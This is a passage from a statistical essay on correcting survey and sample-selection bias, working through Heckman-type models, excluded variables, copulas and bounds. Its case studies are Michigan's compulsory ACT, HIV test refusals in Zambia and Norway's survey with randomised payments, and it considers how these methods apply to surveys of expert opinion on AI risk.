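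These results cover only slopes. Garlick and Hyman left the intercept out of the comparison because their excluded variables changed the share of students taking the exam by far too little for identification at infinity. An earlier draft, *Data vs. Methods* (2016), compared the scores each model predicted with the full distribution after the exam became compulsory. Every model did poorly with only demographic, school and district data and well once it included the student's results on other tests, and the choice of correction made little difference. A 2018 draft reported the same pattern for the mean, with methods that ignored selection doing about as well as the rest.

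Two of these other test results explained 59% of the variation in test-takers' ACT scores, while all the remaining traits together explained 17%. In a survey about AI risk, the equivalent would be a record of how worried people were before the survey, which Pew did not have.

### Is the later cohort a fair benchmark?

The test assumes that the two cohorts would have had the same slopes if every student in both had taken the exam. Garlick and Hyman have some evidence for this. Mean scores differed by only 0.1 points between the two years before the change, and by the same amount between the two years after it. The results also changed little when they used other pairs of years or dropped the reweighting.

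These checks can't detect a change that came with the policy. After 2007, students could take the ACT at their own school, and many would not have chosen to take it. If reluctant students made less effort, the later scores understate what they could have done, and the non-takers' mean of 17.65 is too low. The student body was also getting poorer, with the share receiving free or reduced-price lunches rising from 20% to 28%. Garlick and Hyman don't list this among the traits in their reweighting. At 2.87 points per student receiving these lunches, the rise could account for about 0.2 of the 1.1-point drop in the average.

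The slopes are less vulnerable to this problem because the regressions include lunch status. But the reweighting alone moved the benchmark income gap from 2.55 to 2.87 points, a change about a third as large as the uncorrected regression's error. The benchmark is accurate enough to reject a method that puts poorer students ahead, but not to rank methods whose errors differ by a few hundredths.

### A curve that is nearly a straight line

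Heckman's model without an excluded variable did worst in every column, mainly because the inverse Mills ratio can be nearly linear in the selection index. For four groups at equally spaced points on the index, with 16%, 31%, 50% and 69% chances of being observed, the ratios are 1.53, 1.14, 0.80 and 0.51. A straight line fits all four values to within 0.03.

Suppose that the index is a single trait, x, which also affects the outcome. The model for the people observed is then

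μ + bx + ρσλ(x), where λ(x) is close to 0.82 − 0.68x

If ρσ rises by 1, b rises by 0.68 and μ falls by 0.82, all of the model's predictions stay within 0.03 of where they were, so the observed outcomes give almost no reason to prefer either version. But if the four groups are equally common, the estimated average for the whole population falls by about 1. On the log-odds scale, a fall of that size takes a 5% chance of catastrophe to 1.9%.

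Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions*, note that the problem is worse when the index covers a narrow range. It is also worse when few people respond, because the inverse Mills ratio is closest to a straight line at low response rates. In a survey whose response rates run from 5% to 30% across different kinds of people, the ratio stays within 0.02 of a straight line.

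An excluded variable helps by changing the inverse Mills ratio, λ, while x stays fixed. In Michigan, students' ordinary traits explained 98 to 99% of the variation in λ when Garlick and Hyman left out distance and weather, and 94 to 98% when they included them. An R² of 0.98 makes the variance of the estimated ρσ about 50 times what it would be if λ were unrelated to those traits.

A large sample reduces sampling error, but the correction still depends on the small part of the Mills ratio, λ, that departs from a straight line. If the relationship between scores and a trait is slightly curved, the correction can pick up that curve as selection, which shifts all the slopes. Garlick and Hyman also rejected the assumption of normality, even in random samples of 1% of the data. When they kept parts of the normal model but gave the correction term more variation of its own, using either a more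 flexible selection equation or a polynomial in place of λ, the average squared error fell by almost half.

Heckman's test correctly detected selection but did not show that the correction would make most of the slopes worse. The coefficient on the inverse Mills ratio was significant at the 0.1% level in five of the six versions of the normal model. In simulations reported in *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem*, Yamagata and Orme (2005) found that when collinearity is bad, maximum likelihood can falsely indicate severe selection if the distribution is non-normal, and one common version of the test becomes unreliable.

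*The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) reviewed simulation studies of the correction, in which researchers generate the data and so know the right answer. It recommended checking for collinearity before choosing a method. If there is none, maximum likelihood is the better choice, and the two-step method also gives reasonable results. If there is collinearity, the most robust of the simple methods is ordinary regression on the people observed, or a two-part model. The Michigan results fit that advice, although the most robust method there still understated the income gap by a third.

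### The dispute over medical spending

Health economists argued over the two-part model in the 1980s. Many people spend nothing on medical care in a given year, so Naihua Duan and colleagues estimated the chance that a person spends anything and then, separately, how much the spenders spend. Joel Hay and Randall Olsen defended the selection model, in which unrecorded causes can affect both parts. The second part of a two-part model has no inverse Mills ratio and therefore avoids the collinearity, but it can't be used to estimate what non-spenders would have spent if they had sought care.

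The exchange continued with a 1987 simulation study by Willard Manning, Duan and William Rogers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable*, take the study to show that both of Heckman's estimators can perform poorly without an excluded variable. They accept the two-part model as an alternative when researchers are interested only in changes in the observed outcome.

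A two-part model can suit medical spending, because someone who saw no doctor really did spend nothing. If 80% of people spend an average of $500 and the rest spend nothing, average spending is $400, and an insurer setting a budget doesn't need to know what the other 20% would have spent. But an expert who ignores a survey still has an opinion, so it would make no sense to record it as zero. A two-part model of an expert survey would describe how many people reply and what those people think, but would leave open the original question of what everyone else thinks.

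### Doing without an excluded variable

Gary Chamberlain showed in 1986 that, without the assumption of normally distributed errors, the data don't determine the slopes unless there is an excluded variable or some other restriction. His result applies when the chance of being observed depends on a linear index of people's traits, as in Heckman's selection equation. Pan and Zhang, and separately Kim and Lee, prove that the slopes can be recovered without an excluded variable if that chance depends on the traits in a more complicated way.

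As an invented example, suppose 15% of researchers with 2 years of experience answer a survey about AI risk, 8% of those with 10 years, and 15% of those with 20 years. If the selection bias depends only on the chance of replying, it is the same at 2 years as at 20, and it cancels out when the analyst compares the two groups. If the average log-odds among respondents are −2.6 at 2 years and −3.5 at 20 years, the drop of 0.9 over 18 years gives a slope of −0.05 per year.

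The analyst can then find how the bias changes with the response rate. If the bias is unchanged, the slope implies an average of −3.0 at 10 years. If the respondents' average is −2.7, the bias must be 0.3 higher where 8% reply than where 15% do.

As in the childcare example without the normal curve, the level of the bias is unknown. If the bias is zero where 15% reply, the average log-odds among researchers with 2 years of experience is −2.6, or a risk estimate of 6.9%. If the bias there is 1, the average is −3.6, or 2.7%.

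The method recovers slopes but not the intercept. Kim and Lee set the intercept to zero because they cannot separate it from the selection bias, and they refer to work that estimates it using identification at infinity and an excluded variable. Pan and Zhang's theorem also concerns the coefficients on people's traits. Since they leave the form of the selection term open, that term would absorb any constant in the same way.

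The two proofs put slightly different conditions on who is observed. Kim and Lee need at least one continuous trait, such as age or income. If it is the only trait, two of its values must give the same chance of being observed, as in the example. If there are two continuous traits, the rate at which one offsets the other must vary from person to person. In an ordinary probit that rate is constant, so the method fails with the selection equation that Heckman used. Pan and Zhang do not require a continuous trait, but with fewer than two continuous traits, some trait must have two values that give the same chance of being observed, for example because the chance rises and then falls.

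Both proofs also assume that the outcome is linear in the traits, and they rely on this assumption in place of an excluded variable. In the example, the analyst can attribute the 0.3 to selection only by assuming that opinion changes linearly with experience. If mid-career researchers are more worried than a straight line would predict, the 0.3 has nothing to do with who replied. Kim and Lee defend the assumption by citing a long line of research in which a linear equation describes log earnings well. They add that the outcome equation can include squares and other nonlinear terms as long as these don't account for all the nonlinearity in selection. There is no comparable body of work on how opinions about AI risk vary with age or seniority.

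The Michigan data provide an indirect test. The two methods based on the flexible logit used squares and combinations of traits in the equation for taking the exam but not in the equation for scores. In effect, this made those terms excluded variables. Even with distance and weather added, these methods did not reliably beat the uncorrected regression.

Kim and Lee's own results also suggest some caution. They estimated racial and gender wage gaps from American survey data, and their estimates often fell outside the range given by Bo Honoré and Luojia Hu's method, which keeps the linear index but produces bounds instead of a single figure. If both methods' assumptions were true, this should happen only through sampling error, so at least one set of assumptions is probably wrong for those data.

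Other researchers estimate a range instead of a single figure, which lets them make weaker assumptions. Lee and Liu (2025), in *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection*, extend an approach that David Lee introduced in 2009 for experiments in which some outcomes are missing. It requires neither an excluded variable nor the assumption of a normal distribution. They applied it to a job training programme and found that extending training from about a week and a half to nine months raised log weekly earnings by at least 0.224. This figure covers only people who would have had a job, and therefore recorded earnings, whatever amount of training they received. In a survey, the corresponding group would be people who reply under every condition the surveyor tries, which leaves out anyone who would never reply.

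## HIV tests refused in Zambia: the interviewer as excluded variable

Someone who refuses an HIV test may already know the result and refuse because of it, whereas a Michigan student who skipped the ACT did not know what score they would have got. Health ministries estimate how common HIV is from household surveys in which staff ask for a blood sample, and many people say no. In the Demographic and Health Surveys, a series of national surveys in developing countries, the share who took the test has ranged from 97% among women in Rwanda in 2005 to 63% among men in Malawi in 2004.

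*A Simultaneous Equation Approach to Estimating HIV Prevalence with Non-Ignorable Missing Responses* (Marra, Radice and colleagues, 2016) cites several studies that followed the same people over time and found that those with HIV were less likely to consent to testing. Fear that others would find out is a likely reason. If people with HIV refuse more often, prevalence among those tested is lower than in the whole population, and weighting by age or region will not fix it.

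*Correcting HIV prevalence estimates for survey nonparticipation using Heckman-type selection models* (Bärnighausen, Bor and colleagues, 2011) applied the correction to Zambia's 2007 survey. In that survey, 28% of 7,146 eligible men and 23% of 7,408 eligible women did not take the HIV test. Of the men who took it, 12% had HIV. Imputation, which predicts each missing result from the person's recorded traits, also gave 12% for men, while the selection model gave 21%.

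The model's estimate of rho for men was −0.75 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.18). The negative sign means that men who were more willing to be tested than expected from their records were less likely to have HIV. Bärnighausen and colleagues found no such correlation for women. The model implied that 53% of the men who refused consent had HIV.

### What an interviewer can and cannot change

The main excluded variable was the interviewer's identity, which the survey recorded as an anonymous code. An experienced or sympathetic interviewer may persuade more people to give blood, but cannot change whether they are infected. Bärnighausen and colleagues also used a second variable, whether the team visited on its first day in the area, presumably because that left more time to return to people who were out.

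As an invented example, suppose that organisers send two interviewers to randomly chosen halves of a town. The first persuades 90 of every 100 men to take the test and finds 13 infections. The second persuades 70 and finds 9. Suppose also that the first could persuade any man the second could. Then the 20 men in every 100 whom only the first can persuade include 4 infections, a rate of 20%, compared with 13% among the 70 whom either can persuade, so the more reluctant men are more likely to be infected.

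Ten of every 100 men refuse both interviewers, so their HIV status is unknown. The town's prevalence is 13% if none of them has HIV and 23% if all do. Extrapolating from the other two groups with the normal model gives a prevalence of about 26% among these ten men and 15.6% in the town.

### A yes-or-no outcome

Heckman's outcome was a wage, which can take many values, but an infection is either present or absent. Azzalini and colleagues trace the extension to such outcomes to a 1981 paper by Van de Ven and Van Praag. The analyst assumes a hidden score, xβ + u, and treats a person as infected if it is above zero. Like the inclination to work, this score has no natural unit, so the analyst sets the standard deviation of u to 1. This removes σ from the model and leaves rho as the only link between the two equations.

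Adding a multiple of the inverse Mills ratio to a probability could push it below 0 or above 1, so analysts usually fit this version by maximum likelihood. For a person with given traits and a given interviewer, let C be the chance of consenting, H the chance of having HIV, and J the chance of both. C and H each come from a probit, and J depends on C, H and rho. A person who tests positive contributes J to the likelihood, one who tests negative contributes C − J, and one who refuses contributes 1 − C.

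Once the model is fitted, the chance that a person who refused has HIV is

(H − J) / (1 − C)

If rho is zero, J equals C × H and the expression reduces to H, which is what imputation assumes. If rho is negative, J is smaller and the chance is higher. The analyst then averages the results of those who took the test and the predicted chances of everyone else.

An analyst could use the same model to estimate the share of Pew's experts who thought major harm from AI was extremely or very likely, because each expert either gave one of those answers or did not.

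### Assignment that was not random

In the invented town, each of the two interviewers worked with a randomly chosen half of the people. In *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* (2015), McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues report that organisers of the actual surveys assigned interviewers to regions and tended to match them to respondents by sex and language. The objection is that this assignment was not random. The reply is that the surveys record region, sex and language, so the model can control for them, and the remaining variation in who interviewed whom is probably close to random.

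That argument covers only matching on recorded traits. Palma, Marra and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, suggest that supervisors may have sent their best interviewers to the most difficult areas. If those areas also had more HIV than their recorded traits would predict, persuasive interviewers would find more infections for a reason unrelated to who refused. The model's prevalence estimate would then be too high, because the extra infections would look like evidence that reluctant people are more likely to be infected. They regard the exclusion assumption as untestable and recommend that surveys assign interviewers at random within areas, which earlier fieldwork had shown to be feasible.

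According to *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable* (2016), the organisers of a household survey in Mochudi, Botswana, decided in advance, at random, where to send interviewers. Of 4,997 adults, 81% had an HIV result, and most of the others had refused the test.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random*, used the interviewers' characteristics as excluded variables for these data. Instead of a normal distribution, they assumed that changing the interviewer multiplies everyone's chance of refusing by the same factor. In the invented town, the first interviewer's refusal rate is a third of the second's, so under this assumption each man is a third as likely to refuse the first as the second. The men who refuse either interviewer then have the same infection rate as the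 20 men who make up the difference in refusals, 20%, and the town's prevalence is 15.0%.

Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption for Mochudi by arguing that an interviewer's traits and a respondent's HIV risk factors are unlikely to interact in causing refusals. Even with random assignment, the amount of selection is hard to estimate precisely. *On Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonignorable Missing Data Using Instrumental Variables* (2023) used a different model on the same survey, with one excluded variable, whether the interviewer was in the top quarter for experience. Its prevalence estimate was substantially higher than the uncorrected one, but the interval for its selection parameter ran from −5.98 to 2.28, so the data were compatible with no selection or with selection in the opposite direction.

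### When rho runs to its limit

The estimate of rho sometimes ends up at −1 or 1. McGovern and colleagues found this in Ghana's 2003 survey, where only 1.6% of the men who took the test had HIV. The likelihood kept rising as rho approached 1, and the fitted model implied that almost none of the men who refused had HIV. With so few infections, a chance pattern among a few men can determine the estimate.

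They replaced the single best value of rho with an average over all values from −1 to 1, weighted by how well each fits the data, which came to about 0.6. The corrected prevalence was 1.4% either way, so the extreme rho made little difference in a country with little HIV. Rho had the opposite sign in Zambia, which is a reason not to use one survey's rho to correct another.

It is also hard to estimate a separate effect for each of the 89 interviewers who asked for consent in Zambia, because the median interviewer conducted only 25 interviews. Earlier analysts had grouped together everyone with fewer than 50, as if they were all equally persuasive. McGovern and colleagues instead gave each interviewer a single persuasiveness score. They also found that interviewers' persuasiveness was related to the kind of people they interviewed, and added the average traits of each interviewer's respondents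 to the selection equation.

If nobody refused an interviewer, that interviewer's results would be free of selection, which would allow identification at infinity. The Zambian survey had 21 interviewers with perfect consent rates, but each had conducted fewer than ten interviews, and together they had interviewed less than 2% of the respondents.

### How wide the intervals should be

Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, independently repeated the Zambian analysis. Their correction raised estimated HIV prevalence from 12.3% to 20.1% for men and from 16.1% to 18.5% for women, close to the original results. Their interval for men was only 2.3 percentage points wide because they treated the estimated rho as exact, which they acknowledged as a limitation.

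McGovern and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many samples from the survey data and repeating the whole estimation on each. The table gives the results for Zambian men in 2007.

| Correction | Prevalence | Interval, rho treated as known | Interval, rho treated as uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Houle | 20.1% | 18.9–21.2% | not calculated |
| McGovern, separate effect for each interviewer | 20.1% | 19.0–21.3% | not calculated |
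| McGovern, one score per interviewer | 16.3% | 15.3–17.3% | 11.0–18.4% |
| McGovern, one score, averaged over rho | 15.5% | 14.5–16.5% | 10.2–17.9% |

Both intervals in the last column include the uncorrected 12.1%. The change of method also roughly halved the original correction. McGovern and colleagues suggest that part of this drop may be an error introduced by their own method, because noise in the estimated scores could weaken the correction.

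*National HIV prevalence estimates for sub-Saharan Africa*, which covered 12 surveys, found the same problem with precision. Correcting for selection made the intervals on average 4.5 times as wide as those from imputation. The corrected prevalence was higher than the unadjusted figure in 10 of the surveys for men and 11 for women, but for men it was significantly higher only in Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Zambia.

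### Replacing the normal curve

A copula is a formula that combines two probabilities into the probability that both events happen, as C and H are combined into J in the model above. The usual copula comes from the joint normal distribution, but an analyst can keep both probits and choose another. Some copulas link refusal and infection about equally strongly at all levels of reluctance, while others concentrate the link among the most reluctant people. The choice therefore affects the estimate for the ten men in the invented town who refuse both interviewers. Azzalini and colleagues doubt that copulas are a natural choice for outcomes that are not continuous, and note that the strength of the link is harder to interpret.

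In *On the Assumption of Bivariate Normality in Selection Models*, McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2015) tried several copulas on the 2007 Zambia data and obtained similar HIV prevalences with all of them. Their estimates were 21% for men (interval 16% to 25%) and 19% for women (13% to 24%). The interval for men excludes 12%, unlike the bootstrap intervals in the table. In simulations, they also showed that the normal model can give biased answers when its assumption is false.

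The results were different in Tanzania, where Palma and colleagues fitted 19 copulas to a 2016–17 survey in which 84% of men took the test. Ordinary weighting gave an HIV prevalence of 3.8%. One group of copulas gave 4 to 5%, and another, which fitted the data substantially better, gave 6 to 8%. The best-fitting copula gave 7.9%, which implies that about a third of the men who didn't take the test had HIV. The better fit is some reason to believe the higher estimates, but a mistake elsewhere in the two equations can also make one copula fit better than another. When Palma and colleagues left out people who had not been interviewed, the estimated selection bias changed in size and direction across the surveys.

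In *Adjusting for selection effects in epidemiologic studies*, Geneletti, Mason and Best (2011) criticised the original Zambian study because its estimate of rho depended entirely on the choice of excluded variable and the assumed distributions. A significant rho therefore could not by itself show that refusal depended on infection. They advised researchers to report a range of plausible models and suggested trying other excluded variables.

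*Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* compared two excluded variables, the interviewer and a food voucher that the survey had given to some people. Among the women who took the test, 27% had HIV. With the normal model, the corrected figure was 35% using interviewers and 33% using the voucher. With another copula, the figures were 37% and 39%, respectively. All four corrections raised the estimate, but the intervals were much wider with the voucher, 23 to 42% in the normal model.

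### Checks against better data

Nobody went back to test the Zambian men who had refused, so there is no equivalent of the compulsory ACT to check the corrections against. In 2015 McGovern and colleagues were seeking death and treatment records for that purpose.

Lesotho provides an indirect check, because the share of people tested rose sharply between two surveys, from 71% of men and 82% of women in 2004 to 88% and 94% in 2009. Measured prevalence stayed at about 19% for men and 26 to 27% for women, so Clark and Houle infer that the earlier survey's bias was small. Their correction for 2004 was also small, changing men's prevalence from 18.9% to 18.6% and women's from 26.4% to 26.3%. This is some evidence for the method, although the true prevalence could have changed over five years.

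The correction for 2009 is harder to believe. It raised the estimate of HIV prevalence among women from 26.7% to 29.5%, although only 6% were missing. For that to be right, nearly three-quarters of the missing women would need to have HIV. Clark and Houle reported that the model was difficult to fit when so few people were missing.

Palma and colleagues made the next comparison for Zambia, using a 2016 survey by a different programme. A similar share of men took the test (71%), but the correction raised prevalence only from 8.8% to 9.7%, with an interval from 8.3% to 12.5%. That implies a prevalence of about 12% among the men without results, whereas the corrected figure of 20.1% for 2007 implies about 41%.

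Palma and colleagues suggest that wider access to treatment may have reduced the stigma of HIV, giving people less reason to refuse a test. Alternatively, the newer methods may be better, in which case the 2007 correction was too large. The 2016 prevalence would be 6.2% if nobody without a test result had HIV and 35.7% if everyone without one did, so we cannot tell from the data alone which explanation is right.

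### From infections to opinions

In a survey about catastrophe, as in an HIV survey, people may refuse because of the thing the surveyor wants to measure. Hubert Dreyfus declined Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire because of his opinion of its subject. The Zambian study dealt with this kind of refusal by using the interviewer, a feature of how the fieldwork was organised, as its excluded variable. Seniority or country would be a poor excluded variable for AI researchers, because either may affect both whether they reply and what they think. The interviewer's counterparts in an email survey are the person who signs the invitation, the day it goes out and the number of reminders, all of which the organisers can assign at random.

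An interviewer cannot change whether someone is infected, but may change a person's opinion, or at least the answer they give. In *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers*, a study in Zambia, Harling and Bärnighausen (2019) warn that interviewers can substantially affect what people report about themselves by how they frame questions or put respondents at ease. Palma and colleagues recommend selection models for blood tests and other objectively verifiable outcomes. If a well-known AI safety researcher signs half of the invitations, more people may reply, but some may also give a higher risk estimate because the signature reminded them of that researcher's arguments. Varying the day of the invitation or the number of reminders is less likely to influence the estimates, but may also change the response rate less.

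The correction would also have to make up for far more missing data than in Zambia, where 72% of men took the test. If one signatory got replies from 20% of AI researchers and another from 10%, and the signature had no effect on opinions, comparing the two groups would reveal the views of the 10% who reply only to the first. The estimate for the 80% who reply to neither would depend on the assumed link between replying and opinion, whether a normal curve, another copula or a constant factor.

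## Norway's survey with randomised payments: an excluded variable made by design

Supervisors of the HIV surveys may have sent their best interviewers to the most difficult areas. Random assignment rules out this kind of problem. Statistics Norway assigned payments at random in a 2020 survey, and Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) used that survey to test a range of corrections in *Selection in Surveys*. The agency could look up the earnings and employment of everyone it had invited, so the researchers knew the true values for both respondents and nonrespondents. The Michigan test had to rely on a later cohort of students for its benchmark.

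The survey, Norway in Corona Times, asked how the lockdown of March 2020 had affected people's work. Statistics Norway drew 10,000 adults at random from the whole population and invited 92% of them to answer online. It offered most of these people a chance of winning a prepaid card worth 1,000 kroner (about $110) if they finished the questionnaire, and it set the size of that chance at random.

| Chance of winning the card | Share of invitees | Response rate |
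|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 45.7% |
| 1% | 30% | 47.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 47.6% |
| 7% | 7.5% | 51.7% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 51.6% |

The best offer was worth $11 on average. Dutz and colleagues merged the five arms into three groups: no payment, low payment (1% and 5%) and high payment (7% and 10%). The figures below come from the 2022 version of their paper unless dated otherwise.

### A higher response rate and a larger error

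Before the lockdown, the people invited to the online survey earned an average of $3,096 a month, according to official records. Those who replied without a payment had averaged $3,666, and those who replied in the high-payment group had averaged $4,030. The high payment raised the response rate by six percentage points, but it also increased the gap between respondents' average earnings and those of everyone invited, from $570 to about $930.

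Errors of this size could mislead a government. Employment actually fell from 57% before the lockdown to 49% after it, but 58% of high-payment respondents had jobs after the lockdown. Someone who compared that figure with the official pre-lockdown rate would conclude that employment had barely changed.

Weighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status brought the unpaid group's earnings down to $3,389, removing about half the error. But it made other errors worse. In the high-payment group, it raised the estimated share of people who had lost their jobs from 11.2% to 13.7%, when the true share was 9.1%. Dutz and colleagues also tried imputation and machine learning methods, but all of them left substantial bias.

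### Why a random payment is a credible excluded variable

An excluded variable must affect who replies, and the table above shows that the payment did. It must also have no other link to the answers, and the lottery rules out many such links. Because chance alone decided who got which offer, the groups should be alike in everything that happened before the offer, including unrecorded traits. Dutz and colleagues compared the groups' sex, age, schooling, immigration status, earnings and employment, and found no significant differences.

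Randomising the payment doesn't guarantee that it has no effect on people's answers. A payment offered in April could not change what an employer had reported for January, so the exclusion restriction holds for the official records. Dutz and colleagues checked two questionnaire items against those records and found that 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefits and 95% of answers about living with children were accurate, and that accuracy hardly varied with the payment. Opinions can't be checked this way because official records don't contain them.

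Like free childcare, the payment must also not encourage some people while discouraging others, which it could do by offending some who would have helped for nothing. Gautier (2020), in *Relaxing Monotonicity in Endogenous Selection Models and Application to Surveys*, gives the example of someone who talks to one pollster because they went to the same school, but refuses another who has a higher response rate overall. Gautier's alternative allows the excluded variable to attract some people and repel others, but it requires a more complicated model.

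If these conditions hold, any difference between the groups' answers beyond chance must come from who replied. Comparing the groups therefore tests for selection without official records. In the unpaid group, 7.5% of respondents said they had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% in the high-payment group. The shares who reported shorter hours or a layoff also rose with the payment. Organisers of an opinion survey could run the same test.

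The test can miss selection, however. Average earnings after the lockdown were $3,648 among unpaid respondents and $3,677 among high-payment respondents, so the payment seemed to make no difference. The true average was $2,981, so both groups' averages were almost $700 too high.

Few researchers use the test. Dutz and colleagues reviewed survey research published in five leading economics journals from 2015 to 2020. They found that 52% of the surveys researchers ran themselves used an incentive, but only two of the papers reviewed had randomised it.

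### The people persuaded by the payment

Comparing the groups also gives the average answer of the people persuaded to reply by the payment. Of 1,000 people invited without a payment, 457 reply, and they earn 457 × $3,666, or about $1.68 million a month, in total. Of 1,000 offered the high payment, 516 reply and earn 516 × $4,030, or about $2.08 million. If everyone who replies without a payment would also reply with one, the extra 59 people earn the extra $0.40 million, or about $6,800 each. Dutz and colleagues' estimate, from unrounded data, is $6,806.

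The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $1,740. Only about 1,400 people were in the high-payment group, so it rests on roughly 80 people who can't be identified individually. The same calculation gives an impossible 102% for the share of persuaded people who had jobs before the lockdown. But the persuaded people clearly differed in some respects from those who replied for nothing, since about 32% of them had been laid off or furloughed, compared with 3% of the others.

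The payment gives no information about the 48% who would not reply even with the high payment. Their average can still be calculated from the records, because it must bring the overall average to $3,096.

| Group | Share | Monthly earnings before the lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Reply without payment | 46% | $3,666 |
| Reply only with the high payment | 6% | $6,806 |
| Reply in neither case | 48% | about $2,100 |

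Earnings rise from people who responded willingly to those who had to be persuaded, then fall steeply among those who never responded. An analyst with only the survey data would see the rise but not the fall.

### How the standard corrections performed

Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, the data are consistent with pre-lockdown employment of 30% to 83%. Using the random payments narrows the range only to 34% to 83%. This range contains the actual figure, 57%, but is too wide to be of much use.

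Dutz and colleagues then narrowed the ranges by adding the seemingly mild assumption that earnings or employment change in only one direction as people become less willing to reply. None of the new ranges contained the true value. For pre-lockdown earnings, the range was $5,813 to $8,463.

Heckman's model did no better, estimating pre-lockdown employment at 83%. A model that used a straight line in place of the normal curve estimated 77%. Both estimates were less accurate than the unpaid group's uncorrected 63%.

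The two equations from the childcare example show what went wrong. At response rates of 45.7% and 51.6%, the inverse Mills ratios are 0.868 and 0.773:

3,666 = μ + 0.868ρσ

4,030 = μ + 0.773ρσ

Solving the model gives a ρσ of about −3,800 and a population mean of about $7,000, more than twice the true figure. The model treats the rise in earnings as a general tendency for reluctant people to earn more, and applies that tendency to the 48% who never replied.

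The payment was also a weak excluded variable. It changed the ratio by only 0.095, so an error of $100 in the difference between the two averages produces an error of about $800 in the correction. Chance may explain some of the failure, but hardly all of it, because the corrections were far off for every outcome. Identification at infinity was impossible because nearly half of the invitees did not respond even to the best offer.

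### Money and reminders

Statistics Norway also sent reminders, and these brought in different people than the payments did. On 27 April, a week after the invitation, the agency sent its last reminder to people who had not started the survey. In the unpaid group, those who replied before this reminder earned an average of $3,746 a month before the lockdown, and 65% had jobs. Those who replied only after it earned $3,244, and 55% had jobs. People who needed a payment to reply before the reminder earned about $6,800, with a standard error of $1,900.

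Dutz and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing two kinds of nonrespondent. Active nonrespondents see the invitation but decline because the reward is too small for the trouble. They may be busy people with well-paid work, and a payment can persuade them to reply. Passive nonrespondents never see the invitation but might have replied if they had. They may have weaker ties to work. A payment has no effect on them because they don't know about it, but a second email gives them another chance to notice the invitation.

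The explanation fits the data, but Dutz and colleagues did not observe who had opened the emails. The layoffs may also explain why money attracted the people it did, since someone who has just lost income may care more about a prize. In either case, a payment is not just a stronger reminder. Heckman's selection equation has only one term for unrecorded causes, so it cannot represent people who are missing for two reasons that point in opposite directions.

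Researchers who have built surveys for a Heckman correction have often used both money and reminders to encourage responses. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) describes a survey of professors at 158 American institutions that randomised reminders and offered a gift card lottery, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, both or neither. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), 1.9% of academic researchers responded when they got no incentive and no reminders, and even with two incentives and two reminders only about 4.5% did. If money and reminders reach different kinds of academics, a single selection term will mix those kinds together.

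### A model with two kinds of nonrespondent

In Dutz and colleagues' own model, each person has two unrecorded traits. One is resistance to taking part. The other is whether the person first sees an invitation before the reminder, after it or not at all. People reply only if they have seen an invitation and the payment on offer is enough to overcome their resistance.

The model divides the population into nine groups by when people see the invitation (early, late or never) and whether they would reply for nothing, only for the high payment, or for neither. The survey provides averages for only four of these groups, because people in the other five never reply. On its own, the model narrows the range of possible answers no further than the random payments did, so Dutz and colleagues added assumptions.

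They first assumed that resistance is unrelated to when people see the invitation, and a test found no evidence against this. They also assumed that 40% of invitees never saw an invitation, a figure they chose after consulting survey staff at Statistics Norway. Together these assumptions determine the size of every cell. If 60% saw an invitation and 52% replied when offered the high payment, then 8% saw it and still declined, so most of the 48% who never replied had missed the invitation. Heckman's model treated all of them as more extreme versions of the people who had wanted money.

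Dutz and colleagues next assumed that earnings rise with resistance and are lower for people who see the invitation later, both patterns seen among respondents, and that the two effects add up. The resulting ranges contained the true value for five of the six outcomes, whereas the ranges from the model with one kind of nonrespondent never did. Also assuming that earnings rise linearly with resistance narrowed the ranges. The range for average earnings after the lockdown was $2,342 to $3,546 (the true value was $2,981). For earnings before the lockdown, it was $4,171 to $4,376 (the true value was $3,096), which is much closer than $7,000 but further off than the uncorrected average of the unpaid respondents.

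The researchers devised this model after seeing the older methods fail on the same data, so its success there is not an independent test. Changing the share of unread emails from 40% to 32% or 48% made little difference, but the share could be very different in another country or another kind of survey. The model also requires that people's answers stay the same between the first invitation and the last reminder. Dutz and colleagues consider this reasonable for facts about the past, such as January's earnings, but less so for attitudes and beliefs about current or future events.

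### Using reminders alone

*Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024) shows how to make a correction without payments. The survey organiser needs to keep a list of everyone invited, with the dates of each request and reply. The analyst then gives each person one row of data per request, which records whether they had replied by that stage. The invitees after one request and the same invitees after two requests serve as the two groups, which have different response rates but the same members.

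The comparison's weakness is that it uses answers given at different times. It works only if people's views don't change over the survey period, reminders don't influence answers, and late respondents are as accurate on average as early ones. Randomising the number of reminders wouldn't help if answers changed with time, because people still choose when to reply. If a widely reported AI accident happened between two requests in a survey of AI risk, the change in opinion would look like a difference between eager and reluctant respondents.

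Harris and colleagues applied the method to surveys of undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, about 15% of whom replied. Among respondents, 38% of men and 18% of women intended to become entrepreneurs, a gap of 20 percentage points. A simple correction based on the first two requests reduced the gap to 12 points. A fuller version, which used students' traits and up to seven requests, gave a gap of 18 points and showed no significant selection among men or women. The correction raised the standard error of the gap from 0.5 to 2.5 points. Harris and colleagues regard the wider margin of error as more honest, and acknowledge that their estimates depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution.

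They also reconstructed the Norwegian survey's unpaid group from published averages, and treated people who replied before and after the 27 April reminder as the two stages. The next table compares estimates of monthly earnings before the lockdown. The 2025 figure for Dutz and colleagues' model comes from a later version of their paper, which Harris and colleagues quote.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
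| Official records | $3,096 |
| Unpaid respondents, uncorrected | $3,666 |
| Unpaid respondents, weighted by personal traits | $3,389 |
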